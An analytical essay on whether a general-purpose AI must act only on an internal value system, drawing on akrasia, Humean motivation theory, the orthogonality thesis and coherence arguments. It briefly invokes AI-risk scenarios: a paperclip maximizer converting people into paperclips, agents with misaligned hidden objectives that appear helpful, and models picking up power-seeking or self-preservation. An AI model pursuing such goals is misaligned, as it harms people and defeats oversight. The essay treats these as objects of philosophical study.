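# Must a General-Purpose AI Act Only on an Internal Value System? What Impulsive and Self-Defeating Human Behaviour Implies

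## The claim and three ways to read it

Arguments about advanced artificial intelligence often assume that an intelligent agent's behaviour comes from its value system, meaning whatever in the agent ranks outcomes or actions as better or worse and thereby guides what it does. The strong form of this view is that a general-purpose AI must act on its internal value system and on nothing else. Philosophers have argued over the human version since Plato, whose Socrates denied that anyone knowingly takes the worse of two courses, though everyday experience suggests that people often do.

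A student with an exam in the morning decides at eleven to be asleep by half past. She gets into bed on time, picks up her phone, and is still scrolling at one. Nobody is making her do it, and if a friend had asked her at midnight, she would have agreed that it was better to stop. Magalhães, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *An Exploratory Study on Sleep Procrastination*, named this pattern "while-in-bed procrastination". Among the 400 high-school students they surveyed, it correlated only weakly (r = 0.158) with the better-known habit of going to bed late. Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues (2014), in *Bedtime procrastination*, defined that habit as failing to go to bed at the intended time when no external circumstances prevent it. Suh (2026), in *Why we postpone sleep*, observes that people report valuing sleep but repeatedly delay it, and discusses a study that followed residential college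 students with daily diaries and motion sensors. The students went to bed later than intended on 54% of nights, and 99% of them did so at least once in two weeks.

The student is clearly intelligent, so a theory of intelligent action should account for her behaviour. Perhaps she valued the videos more than the sleep, despite what she told her friend. Or perhaps something other than her values kept her scrolling.

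### The claim at work

The philosopher Steve Petersen states the claim while retelling a thought experiment of Nick Bostrom's in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). A paperclip company is the first to build a genuinely intelligent machine, whose ultimate goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. The machine soon surpasses human intelligence and finds ways to turn all available resources, including people, into paperclips. Petersen writes that it is "driven by its own internal value system rather than any actual malice".

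In the paperclip maximizer scenario, the machine's value system and competence together explain the whole catastrophe. The machine never tires of making paperclips, and it never puts off building the next factory while believing it should start. Petersen disagrees with Bostrom about which goals such a machine would end up with, and thinks ethical ones are likelier than Bostrom allows. But he takes for granted that those goals would drive its behaviour.

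*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses similar language, placing goal-directedness "at the core of agency" and warning of systems "driven by misaligned internal objectives" that nonetheless look helpful. This picture of agency is useful for prediction. Bostrom points out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that if designers can give an agent a stable goal, one can predict that the agent will pursue it, and will do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. If an agent sometimes acts on something other than its goals, the prediction will sometimes fail, even for an observer who knows those goals perfectly.

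### What the words mean

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks rather than one specialised function. Its examples include chat systems, image generators and robot controllers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term the same way and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

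Neither definition refers to values. The *International AI Safety Report* even counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures, as general-purpose AI because such models can be adapted to many tasks in biology. AlphaFold hardly acts at all, so it would be odd to credit it with a value system. Conversely, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a planner in pursuit of objectives, although AlphaGo is a very narrow system. The claim is therefore worth testing only for general-purpose systems that also act in pursuit of goals, and the "must" has to come from an argument about acting, because it doesn't follow from the definition of the technology.

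Goal-directed behaviour is harder to define. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a definition from earlier work by MacDermott and colleagues. On this definition, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is, to the extent that one can predict the decision well by assuming it optimises that function. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze scores high on "obtain cheese", while one that wanders at random scores low. Rajcic and Søgaard object that if the cheese is removed, no route is better than any other, so wandering at random becomes indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They conclude that goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective property of the system.

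*As-if values* are values that an observer can read into an agent's behaviour, whether or not anything inside the agent represents them. If as-if values are enough for the claim about AI, an observer can always say that the student at one in the morning values scrolling above sleep, because scrolling is what she does. No behaviour could then count as a counterexample, and the claim would be no help in predicting what an AI will do next. For the claim to have content, "internal value system" must refer to something that could in principle fail to produce a given action.

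A *final goal* is one that an agent seeks for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it seeks as a means. In Petersen's example, a paperclip maximizer wants ore only as a source of raw material for paperclips, and it would stop mining if mining no longer helped. It wants paperclips for their own sake. But Petersen notes that people seem to revise even their final goals, and to think themselves better off for it, as Scrooge does when he comes to prefer good cheer to money.

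A *desire* is a state that moves an agent towards an outcome, whether or not the agent judges the outcome good. The student has a desire to see the next video. Bostrom distinguishes instrumental goals from such states. He dislikes the phrase "AI drives", introduced by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, because it suggests a felt tug that willpower can sometimes resist. He remarks that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it.

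A *value*, in the sense the claim requires, is something the agent herself ranks higher or lower. The student values sleep, and she may value entertainment too. Her *better judgement*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains the term, is only her judgement about which option is better, all things considered, and it can be mistaken. The same entry describes Jimmy, who picks chocolate mousse over a bowl of dry cereal while knowing that the cereal is healthier. Jimmy goes against one consideration he accepts, but he thinks the mousse is the better dessert overall, so his choice needs no explanation. The student would be in Jimmy's position if she thought the videos were worth a bad morning, but she doesn't.

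The remaining possibility is a *goal assigned from outside*. Carlsmith allows that a system may plan towards an objective when given a task and otherwise have no objectives of its own. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes recent AI agents similarly, as systems that plan, use tools and break tasks into parts but still depend on instructions from others. How capably a system pursues such a goal is a separate question from whether the goal ever becomes the system's own value or only guides it during the task.

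### Weak, exclusive and endorsed

People who say that an AI must act on its values may have any of three things in mind.

On the *weak reading*, an agent needs some internal source of motivation in order to act at all. A system with a perfect model of the world but no tendency to bring about one thing over another would do nothing. A counterexample would be an agent that acts without any internal motivation, such as one moved by information alone. The student is not a counterexample, because her urge to scroll is internal. At first sight, neither is an AI that carries out somebody else's instruction, because something in the system still has to turn the instruction into action. The weak reading is plausible partly because it requires so little of an agent.

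The *exclusive reading*, which the word "only" implies, is that every action of the agent comes from its value system. A single action from another source would refute it, such as one caused by a habit or urge that moves the thumb without ranking anything as better than anything else. The dispute will be over what counts as another source. A defender can reply that the student's urge was itself a brief, local ranking that put the next video above sleep, and that this ranking prevailed over others. But if every state that moves an agent counts as a ranking for that reason alone, the exclusive reading becomes the same as the weak one. A defender therefore has to name some difference between ranking an outcome and merely being pulled towards it, and then show that human action always involves the ranking.

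On the *endorsed reading*, every action comes from one unified value system that the agent endorses, meaning that the agent stands behind its motives on reflection and doesn't merely have them. An action from a motive that the agent disowns would refute this reading, as would an agent whose values do not form one system. Petersen discusses Hortense, an imaginary woman whom the philosopher Sharon Street based on an example of Derek Parfit's. Hortense cares nothing about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on the anaesthetic, knowing that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel. Petersen suggests that conflict this deep is evidence of more than one agent in the same body, in which case each agent could still be unified. That is a reasonable suggestion about Hortense, who is bizarre, but it is much harder to accept about a student distracted by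 a phone.

The endorsed reading entails the exclusive one, and if the exclusive reading is true of an agent, that agent also has the internal source of motivation that the weak reading requires. Neither entailment holds in reverse, so a case that refutes the endorsed reading may not refute the exclusive one.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, does not need the exclusive reading. He adds in a parenthesis that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". Carlsmith says he does not assume that an agentic planner plans in all circumstances, and he observes that much of what humans do looks more like pulling a hand off a hot stove than like planning a trip to New York. The "only" usually appears when people shorten these arguments, as in the one-line version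 of the paperclip story.

### What a human counterexample can prove

Taken at its most general, the claim has this form:

*Necessarily, for every x: if x is generally intelligent, then x acts only on its value system.*

Suppose a generally intelligent student acts, even once, on something other than her internal value system. The claim is that this cannot happen, so one case is enough to make it false, no matter how rare such cases are or whether she regrets what she did.

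The inference stops there. It does not follow that any AI will act against its values, or that one is likely to. Human urges may come from our having bodies and an evolutionary history, and not from our intelligence. Bostrom warns at length against reading human motives into machines: an evolved creature can be expected to care about food, injury or offspring, while an artificial mind need not care about any of them in the slightest. By the same reasoning one should not assume that it will share the student's weakness for screens. (Nor, one might add, should one assume that it will resemble an ideal planner, which is also a human invention.)

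A defender of the claim can respond in a few ways. One is to insist that the student acted on her values after all. Another is to limit the claim to machines. This is legitimate, but the "must" then needs support from facts about how people build and train AI systems rather than from what general intelligence requires. The defender can also soften "must" into a forecast that very capable systems will mostly act on their values. One student's evening wouldn't refute that forecast, but it allows exceptions, and in a powerful system the exceptions might matter a good deal.

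### Which lapses count

A bad night with a phone can be any of several things, and they do not bear equally on the claim.

| Kind of behaviour | What marks it | The student and her phone |
|---|---|---|
| Akrasia (weakness of will) | The agent intentionally and freely does one thing while judging that another available course is better | She thinks "I should stop now", could stop, and opens another video. |
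| Impulsive action | A cue or urge prompts the act without, or ahead of, deliberation | The screen lights up and she has unlocked it before giving it any thought. |
| Compulsion | The agent cannot resist the urge, as opposed to merely failing to | She tries as hard as she can to put the phone down and is unable to. |
| Perverse action | The agent acts because the act is bad, forbidden or harmful to her, or for no good she can name | She plays one more video because it will wreck her morning. |
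| Plain error | The agent has a fact wrong, or her body slips | She misreads the clock and believes it is still eleven. |

Plain error doesn't count against any of the three readings, because the student who misreads the clock still acts on her values, but with bad information. The philosopher Donald Davidson's definition of akrasia, or weakness of will, excludes such cases. It requires that the agent act intentionally, believe an alternative is open to her, and judge that alternative better, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* illustrates the first condition with a parent who has decided not to turn on the light over a sleeping baby, but sneezes so violently that an arm hits the switch. The parent isn't weak-willed, because turning on the light wasn't intentional.

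Compulsion is a more awkward case, because an agent who could not have done otherwise may not be *acting* in the sense the claim requires. The claim would be easier to defend if all apparent akrasia turned out to be compulsion. J. L. Austin gave a counterexample, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, in which he takes two portions of ice cream at a college dinner where there is one for each guest. He does not snatch or lose control of himself, and he wrote that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

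A change of mind doesn't count as akrasia either, because akrasia requires the student to act against a judgement she still holds while she is scrolling. If she decides at midnight that the exam doesn't matter, she is acting on her new judgement.

The 54% figure for sleep does not show how many of those late nights were akratic. In the college study, the most common reason students gave for a late night was losing track of time (32.6%), followed by wanting time to themselves (20%). Losing track of time looks like inattention or impulse, but wanting time alone could be like Jimmy's mousse, something the student thinks is worth losing sleep for. Suh also describes people with insomnia who put off going to bed until they are tired enough to sleep, which is not a lapse.

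The argument against the endorsed reading, however, depends on a case like one the philosopher Michael Bratman describes, not on the number. A man called Sam is deep into a bottle of wine, though he needs a clear head in the morning. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway.

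## Why intelligent action is thought to need values

Sam thinks it would be best to abstain, but he drinks anyway because he wants wine. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs, even beliefs about what it would be good to do, never move anyone to act unless some desire is also present.

Hume's view provides one of four arguments that an intelligent agent needs something like values to act. The other three start from choice, learning and consistency. The four are easy to confuse, but some support much stronger conclusions than others.

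### Belief and desire

The modern version of Hume's argument comes from Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*. As Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, sets it out, it runs roughly like this:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.
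4. So every motivating reason includes a desire.

The "fit" of a mental state depends on what happens to it when the agent perceives that the world is otherwise. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when the agent perceives that not-*p*, whereas a desire that *p* tends to persist and disposes the agent to bring *p* about. The student with the exam believes that her phone is charged until she sees the red battery icon, but her desire for a charged phone persists and leads her to look for the cable. A complete motivating reason pairs the desire with a belief about means, here the belief that plugging the phone in will charge it.

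Most of the dispute is about step 3. Smith has to rule out what philosophers call a "besire", a single state that represents the world as a belief does and also moves the agent as a desire does. He thought the idea "plain incoherent", because a besire that *p* would have to both vanish and persist when the agent perceived that not-*p*. Bromwich answers that the two directions of fit can concern different things. A man's belief that adultery is wrong can dispose him to be faithful while he holds it, and without contradiction he would give it up if he met a decisive reason to think it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) credits the philosopher Margaret Little with much the same answer.

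Smith also argues that such states are implausible even if they are coherent. Depressed people, he says, can keep all their views about what is worth doing and lose every motivation to do it. If the belief remains when the motivation has gone, the two were separate states. Bromwich objects that Smith asserts this without arguing for it, and cites studies in which depressed people also think irrationally and judge themselves and their future too negatively. The studies complicate the example, but they hardly refute it. Someone can have a distorted view of her own prospects and still believe, correctly, that she ought to ring her mother.

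Bromwich proposes that every belief, moral or not, can motivate an agent without a separate desire, because part of believing something is being disposed to act, think and expect as if it were true. In one example, a researcher called Margot supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered, yet she shakes her head when a colleague asks whether she knew, and she has no expectation about what an article on flatbacks will report. It is hard to see in what sense she believes it. But the example also stipulates that Margot has no desire to be dishonest. If she had that desire, she could easily hold the belief and still shake her head. Similarly, a conservationist and a poacher can both believe that flatbacks are rare and act very differently because they want different things.

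Thomas Nagel raises a different objection, which does not undermine Smith's conclusion. May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, explains Nagel's distinction between motivated and unmotivated desires. A motivated desire is one the agent has for a reason, such as wanting a painkiller because he thinks it will relieve his headache. An unmotivated desire is one he just finds in himself, like a sudden urge to touch someone's elbow. Humeans hold that every chain of reasons ends in an unmotivated desire, while Nagel and the rationalists who followed him hold that some end in a belief.

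In an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town and, at university, sees a film about the plight of textile workers in the southern United States. She comes to believe that she has a moral obligation to help, and because of that belief she gives a few hours a week to a boycott. A Humean has to identify an earlier desire that the belief serves. Sinhababu (2009) argues that Roberta already wanted other people not to suffer, and that her shock at the film is evidence of this desire. May replies that we can stipulate a Roberta without such a desire, and that Humeans must explain why she is impossible. But stipulating her doesn't show that any real person is like her, and people's own reports of why they acted are poor evidence either way.

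For the claim about AI, the two sides' agreement matters more than who is right about Roberta. May points out that rationalists accept that doing something intentionally always requires a desire to do it, in the broad sense of a state whose function is to bring about its content. Both rationalists and Humeans think Roberta has a desire to help, but they disagree about where it came from.

That agreement largely supports the weak reading. Some anti-Humeans, however, think that a belief can move an agent directly. Such an agent would be close to a counterexample, because information alone would seem to move her. But on Bromwich's account, the belief moves her because a disposition to act is part of it. A library containing the same sentence has no such disposition and does not act.

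The argument supports only the weak reading, because it uses "desire" so broadly. For Smith, a desire is a bundle of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. When he considered hopes and wishes as possible exceptions, he widened the term to "pro-attitude" to include them. An urge to scroll easily qualifies. So does the state of a man who turns on any radio he believes to be off, an example May adapts from the philosopher Warren Quinn. The man has no aversion to silence and sees nothing good in a radio being on. May grants that he has a desire to turn on the radio, but denies that it makes sense of what he does. If such a man is possible, the exclusive reading is false, even though he satisfies the weak one.

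*Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith in the same journal, argued that he had missed the central issue and had not settled it in Hume's favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats Humeanism as the dominant view, and leaves open whether the dispute is about concepts or about facts.

### Whether the orthogonality thesis depends on Hume

Bostrom uses Hume to defend his thesis that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. If Hume is right, a machine could believe every moral truth without caring about any of them. This would answer a critic who says that a superintelligence could not be devoted to making paperclips, because it would discover moral truths and believing them would make it care about them.

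Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong and some beliefs do motivate action. The machine might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation from its moral beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or its makeup might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human belief or desire, in which case a theory of how the two interact wouldn't apply.

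Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, thinks the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and one whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down can't function at all. He sets such goals aside and defends the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any final goal. Denying this for some goal, he argues, requires the strong claim that even a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources could not design an efficient machine that pursued it.

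Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong argues here that an intelligent system must have goals. Armstrong writes in a footnote that "We need to assume it has goals, of course", and offers an informal test: if a system starts from very different positions and still ends up making ice cream, ice cream is among its goals. The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals an intelligent agent could have, so it doesn't require the agent to act only on an internal value system. The machine with overriding desires even has a second source of motivation, which those desires outweigh.

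### Choosing among outcomes

Suppose a system can predict the results of its actions well enough to bring about any of a thousand outcomes. The predictions alone do not determine which outcome is better. To act, the system has to choose one, and to choose well it needs a way to rank them from better to worse. Greater intelligence makes more outcomes reachable, so a more capable system depends more on its ranking.

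*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, draws a related connection between long tasks and wanting things "in the behaviorist sense", meaning as judged by what a system does. The essay describes the point as seeming almost tautological. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that the book takes a similar approach, holding that AI has no wants of its own but that people can reason about it as though it did. Reasoning this way may be a good way to forecast what an AI will do, but neither argument shows that an AI must have internal values, which is the claim at issue.

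The argument from choice also has two gaps. First, a system that tossed a coin to pick among a thousand plans would still be acting, even though it would be hopeless at getting anything in particular done, so the ranking is needed for competence rather than for action. Second, the argument covers only actions that an agent picks from among outcomes it has foreseen, which leaves out the student who unlocks her phone before giving it any thought.

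Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, raises a different objection, that the ranking need not belong to the system. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that evolution selected whole organisms for survival and reproduction, so every animal's abilities serve those ends. AI developers instead adjust a system's parameters until it does well at tasks, and they don't optimise for its persistence. He calls the result "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, doesn't change this by itself, because the developers specify the reward, and training a system to win a game doesn't in itself teach it to want to play.

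Drexler thinks that people could organise very capable AI so that some systems draw up alternative plans, others evaluate them, people choose, and further systems carry out tasks with limited authority and resources. The plans would be information for somebody to use, and no planner would be committed to any of them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes Drexler's side. In *What Does AI Want?*, he writes that without a request, today's systems will "just sit there impassively until the end of time".

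In January 2026 Drexler substantially revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new version lists what he does not claim, and he accepts that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and that language models can pick up human patterns of seeking power or self-preservation from the text they learn from. He also observes that his opponents' claim has to hold for all sufficiently capable AI, whereas his requires only that some capable systems stay bounded. The claim that a general-purpose AI must act only on an internal value system should be tested the same way, because one general-purpose agent whose rankings all came from outside would refute it.

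An obvious reply is that following instructions itself takes a motive. A version of this reply came up on the forum LessWrong, where the MIRI essay appeared as *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. One participant remarked that he could come up with plans for destroying the world without wanting to carry them out. The response was that he had shown only that one can plan for an outcome without wanting that outcome, when the question was whether one can plan without wanting anything at all.

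An instruction such as "find the cheapest train to Leeds that arrives before noon" does not by itself make a system act. If the same words appear in a letter the system is translating, it should translate them rather than search for a train. So something in the system must make it treat certain sentences as instructions to carry out, and this must be in place before the instruction arrives. To that extent the reply is correct, and it supports the weak reading.

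It is much less clear that this something is a value. A pocket calculator responds to its plus key because its makers wired it to, and nobody thinks it values addition. May warns against stretching "desire" to cover mere dispositions to pass from one state to another, and a tendency to go from instruction to execution might be only such a disposition. Unlike the calculator, the train-finder has to compare fares and arrival times internally. But the user supplied the standard of comparison, and the next user can reverse it by asking for the most expensive ticket.

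People can also act on someone else's ranking of options. An interpreter at a party conference may translate speeches for a policy she detests, preferring whichever phrases best serve the speaker. Those preferences are in her head, but they aren't her view of the policy. She does have her own motive for being there, perhaps the fee, and one could test this by withdrawing the fee and seeing whether she stays. Comparable evidence that an AI has a motive of its own would be a preference that stays the same when its instructions change.

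An agent repairing a program makes hundreds of choices that the user's request does not settle. The agent might make them according to a value, or only out of a habit from training. Drexler's objection is therefore compatible with the weak reading, that something ranks the outcomes. But it does challenge the inference from there to the claim that the system ranks them by values of its own, and the exclusive reading depends on that inference.

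### Learning what to want

Goals that a programmer writes down soon turn out to be incomplete. Petersen asks whether a machine told to "maximise paperclips" should count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap when used. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so Petersen and Bostrom agree that a machine with complex goals would have to learn them. Learning an instrumental goal is comparatively easy, because the machine can judge it by whether it helps with some further goal. A final goal can't be judged this way, because it serves no further goal.

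Petersen turns this into a dilemma he names after Hume. Suppose the paperclip maximizer changes its final goal. If it had a reason, the old goal must have fallen short of some standard the machine already accepted, and that standard was its real final goal. If it had no reason, the change was arbitrary and the machine learned nothing. So it seems that no agent can learn a final goal.

This seems to support the view that intelligence requires values. Any agent that revises its aims for reasons would have needed an aim to begin with. A standard for judging one goal better than another is also a ranking, whereas Smith's argument required only an impulse to act. Even so, the conclusion would be about where goals come from, and an agent with a deep standard for judging its goals could still impulsively reach for its phone at midnight.

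Petersen thinks the dilemma can be resolved, since people do seem to learn what they really want. Happiness is too vague to guide anybody, as Aristotle complained, so even if Scrooge was after happiness all along, working out what it consists in looks as much like choosing an end as finding a means. Petersen therefore turns to *specificationism*, the view that practical reasoning partly consists in making abstract ends specific enough to act on. The standard for doing so is overall coherence among the agent's beliefs and goals, which he considers substantive enough to guide the reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

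If a machine's goal both requires and forbids making paperclips under 20 nanometres, the goal is incoherent and the machine must revise it. The machine must also revise a goal of making paperclips from a material called phlebotinum if it learns that no such material exists. In these cases a conflict or a belief changes the machine's goal, and no higher goal is needed.

A machine can revise its goals for the sake of coherence without wanting coherence, so a critic could not cite such revision as evidence that Hume was right. Somebody who corrects a sum likewise follows the rules of arithmetic without also needing to want sums to come out right. If following every rule of reasoning required a desire, applying that desire would require another rule, and so on without end.

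Coherence does not determine which of two coherent repairs to make. The machine could drop the demand for tiny clips or drop the ban on them, and Petersen says that it would need tiebreakers. Presumably these come from its other goals. The philosopher Allan Gibbard makes a related point about morality when he says that a thoroughly coherent Caligula, bent on maximising suffering, seems possible. An agent must start with some goals before coherence can reshape them.

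The most developed model that Petersen discusses has the same limitation. It is Bostrom's proposal for value learning, AI-VL, in which the machine is unsure which utility function is the right one and averages over the candidates. For a possible world *w*, the score is

*V*(*w*) = Σ *P*(*U* is right, given *w*) × *U*(*w*),

with the sum running over every candidate *U*. Suppose the machine gives a 30% chance to "every clip counts" and a 70% chance to "only usable clips count". A world with 100 clips, of which 10 are usable, then scores 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37. As the machine learns more, the weights shift and so does its goal. Petersen calls this coherence reasoning, because beliefs and goals shape each other. But the weights depend on a "value criterion" that fixes what it is for a utility function to be right, and he admits that how to specify one is a mystery. A value criterion looks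 very much like the prior standard that the dilemma predicted.

The dilemma's more serious weakness as an argument about AI is that it covers only changes an agent makes for its own reasons. May mentions other ways a person might come by an ultimate desire, such as a moving experience, habituation or a blow to the head with a hammer. Training a neural network is more like these than like Scrooge's reflection, because the developers adjust the parameters, using their own standard of success. A network could come out of training with a new final goal without having judged its earlier goals by any standard, so a system can acquire values without first having any.

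If Petersen is right about coherence, an agent that kept reasoning about its goals would tend to bring them into one system. The endorsed reading requires this unity, but here the agent is still working towards it. It would not follow that every action in the meantime came from a unified system, or that any agent ever achieves one.

### The money pump

The last argument is meant to show that an agent needs unified values because it would be worse off without them. An agent might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and be willing to pay a dollar each time to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and $100, and a trader offers it one swap at a time.

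| Offer | Why the agent accepts | What it then has |
|---|---|---|
| C for A and $1 | It prefers C to A | C and $99 |
| B for C and $1 | It prefers B to C | B and $98 |
| A for B and $1 | It prefers A to B | A and $97 |

The agent is back where it started, but three dollars poorer. If its preferences don't change and the trader keeps offering the same trades, it will have A and one dollar after 33 rounds. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. The agent has followed a *dominated strategy*, one that is worse than some available alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none.

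An agent escapes this particular money pump by ranking A, B and C consistently. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay defending this kind of argument, says explicitly that any order will do. Three pizza toppings, for example, have six strict orderings, and logic doesn't favour any of them. In this respect the argument fits well with the orthogonality thesis.

Writers often use a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to get from a consistent order to something more like a value system. The theorem has four assumptions about preferences over *lotteries*, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities.

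- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
- *Transitivity*: if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if it strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a chance *p* of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- *Continuity*: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

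An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if one can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. That means one can assign each outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*) so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + … + *pₙu*(*xₙ*). The circular trader's preferences break transitivity, and no such numbers can represent them, because *u*(A) would have to be greater than *u*(B), *u*(B) greater than *u*(C), and *u*(C) greater than *u*(A).

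The *coherence argument* about AI combines the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with the money pump. Its first premise is that an agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies. Its second is that sufficiently advanced AI will not follow such strategies. The conclusion is that sufficiently advanced AI will look like an expected-utility maximiser. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems*. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links one set of properties of preferences to another. It includes nothing about dominated strategies or exploitation, so it doesn't establish whether an agent without those properties will lose anything.

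Money pumps are supposed to justify completeness, but Thornley argues that they don't. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars would prefer either pot if it held an extra dollar. She may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, but here adding a dollar to the egg may not create a preference. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. It violates completeness, because she doesn't find either option at least as good as the other.

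A money pump against her would go as follows. She can take the egg with a dollar, or pass and choose between the album and the egg alone. She has no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar, so she may pass. She also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so she may then take the egg. She ends up without the dollar she could have had with it.

But her preferences don't force her to do this. Thornley suggests that she adopt a policy of never choosing an option if she has already turned down one she strictly prefers to it. Once she has turned down the egg with a dollar, the policy rules out the egg alone, so she ends up with the album. She loses nothing, and since she never preferred the egg alone to the album, she hasn't acted against any preference. Thornley shows that the policy protects her from every money pump for completeness, if her strict preferences are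 transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices.

The same policy would stop the circular trader from losing money, but only by making it act against a preference it has at that moment. Having given up A for C, it would have to refuse B because it prefers A to B, even though it also prefers B to C. Incomplete preferences therefore cause an agent much less trouble than circular ones. This matters for the coherence argument because, as Thornley notes, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness.

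One reader who commented on *There are no coherence theorems* thought the title plainly wrong, and said that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of making the argument. The objection has some merit. A trader with circular preferences does lose money, so a looser link between consistency and avoiding losses survives. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends a conclusion of about this strength. Such a force can meet resistance and may take a long time to work. Omohundro (2008) expected AI systems to supply much of it themselves by trying to approximate rational economic behaviour. Thornley usefully distinguishes the claim that an agent *ought* to have tidy preferences from the claim that an advanced AI *will* have them.

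Even if the coherence argument worked completely and every advanced AI chose as if it were maximising one utility function, this would not show that each AI had the unified system of the endorsed reading. The theorem shows only that an agent's choices can be represented by a utility function, and some utility function fits any behaviour if the outcomes are described finely enough. Armstrong distinguishes a *prescriptive* utility function, which the designers write into the program, from a *descriptive* one, which summarises preferences the agent has in some other form. Three machines could make exactly the same choices, one by consulting a stored ranking, another by looking up each choice in a table, and the third by asking its owner. They would have the same descriptive utility function, but only the first would clearly be acting on an internal value system.

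Consistent choice doesn't show that an agent endorses what it chooses, either. If the student picked her phone over sleep every night of term, and no offer ever got her to choose inconsistently, a trader couldn't make money from her, but she could still think every night that she ought to stop.

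## What makes a value system internal

Some utility function fits the student's nights with her phone however she spends them, and anyone can write it down without knowing a thing about her. Her *policy* is the complete rule for what she does next in every situation, given everything that has happened so far. A *history* is a full record of situations and actions from start to finish. For any history *h*, let

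*U*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one her policy picks at that point, and 0 otherwise.

If she follows her policy, she is certain to score 1, the highest possible score, so she maximises *U*. Suppose her policy is to scroll on her phone until one in the morning. Then the history in which she does that scores 1, and the history in which she puts the phone down at midnight scores 0. If she had gone to sleep on time instead, the same recipe would have given that history a score of 1.

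The recipe works even for things that aren't agents. In *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, a LessWrong thread, one participant remarked that a leaf on the wind optimises for following whatever path the laws of physics dictate, and that a theory broad enough to explain anything makes no useful predictions. Another replied that optimisation is a tool for modelling systems, not a theory, and that generality is a virtue in a tool. Once you know that water is optimising something like moving rapidly downhill, you can predict that it will be lower down later. That is true, and you can test the prediction because you can state the downhill function before watching the water. *U* can't be used this way, because you have to know the student's whole policy before you can state it, which leaves nothing to predict.

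Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the construction against the coherence argument. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* recounts his argument that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Both maximise some utility function, but neither is goal-directed in the ordinary sense, which Grace describes as consistently acting to make certain favoured outcomes more likely. So even if every advanced AI maximises expected utility, it doesn't follow that any of them has a goal. Shah does expect people to build goal-directed systems, but that prediction is about how people will build AI and doesn't follow from the theorem.

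One way to restore some content is to let *U* depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, not on how the agent got there. If *U* depends only on whether the student is rested at eight, scrolling until one in the morning no longer scores well. But people also care about how things come about, and some keep a promise whatever the results, so the restriction leaves out some real values. The restriction also needs a justification. Training might provide one, since developers who grade a system by its results may well produce a system that cares about results.

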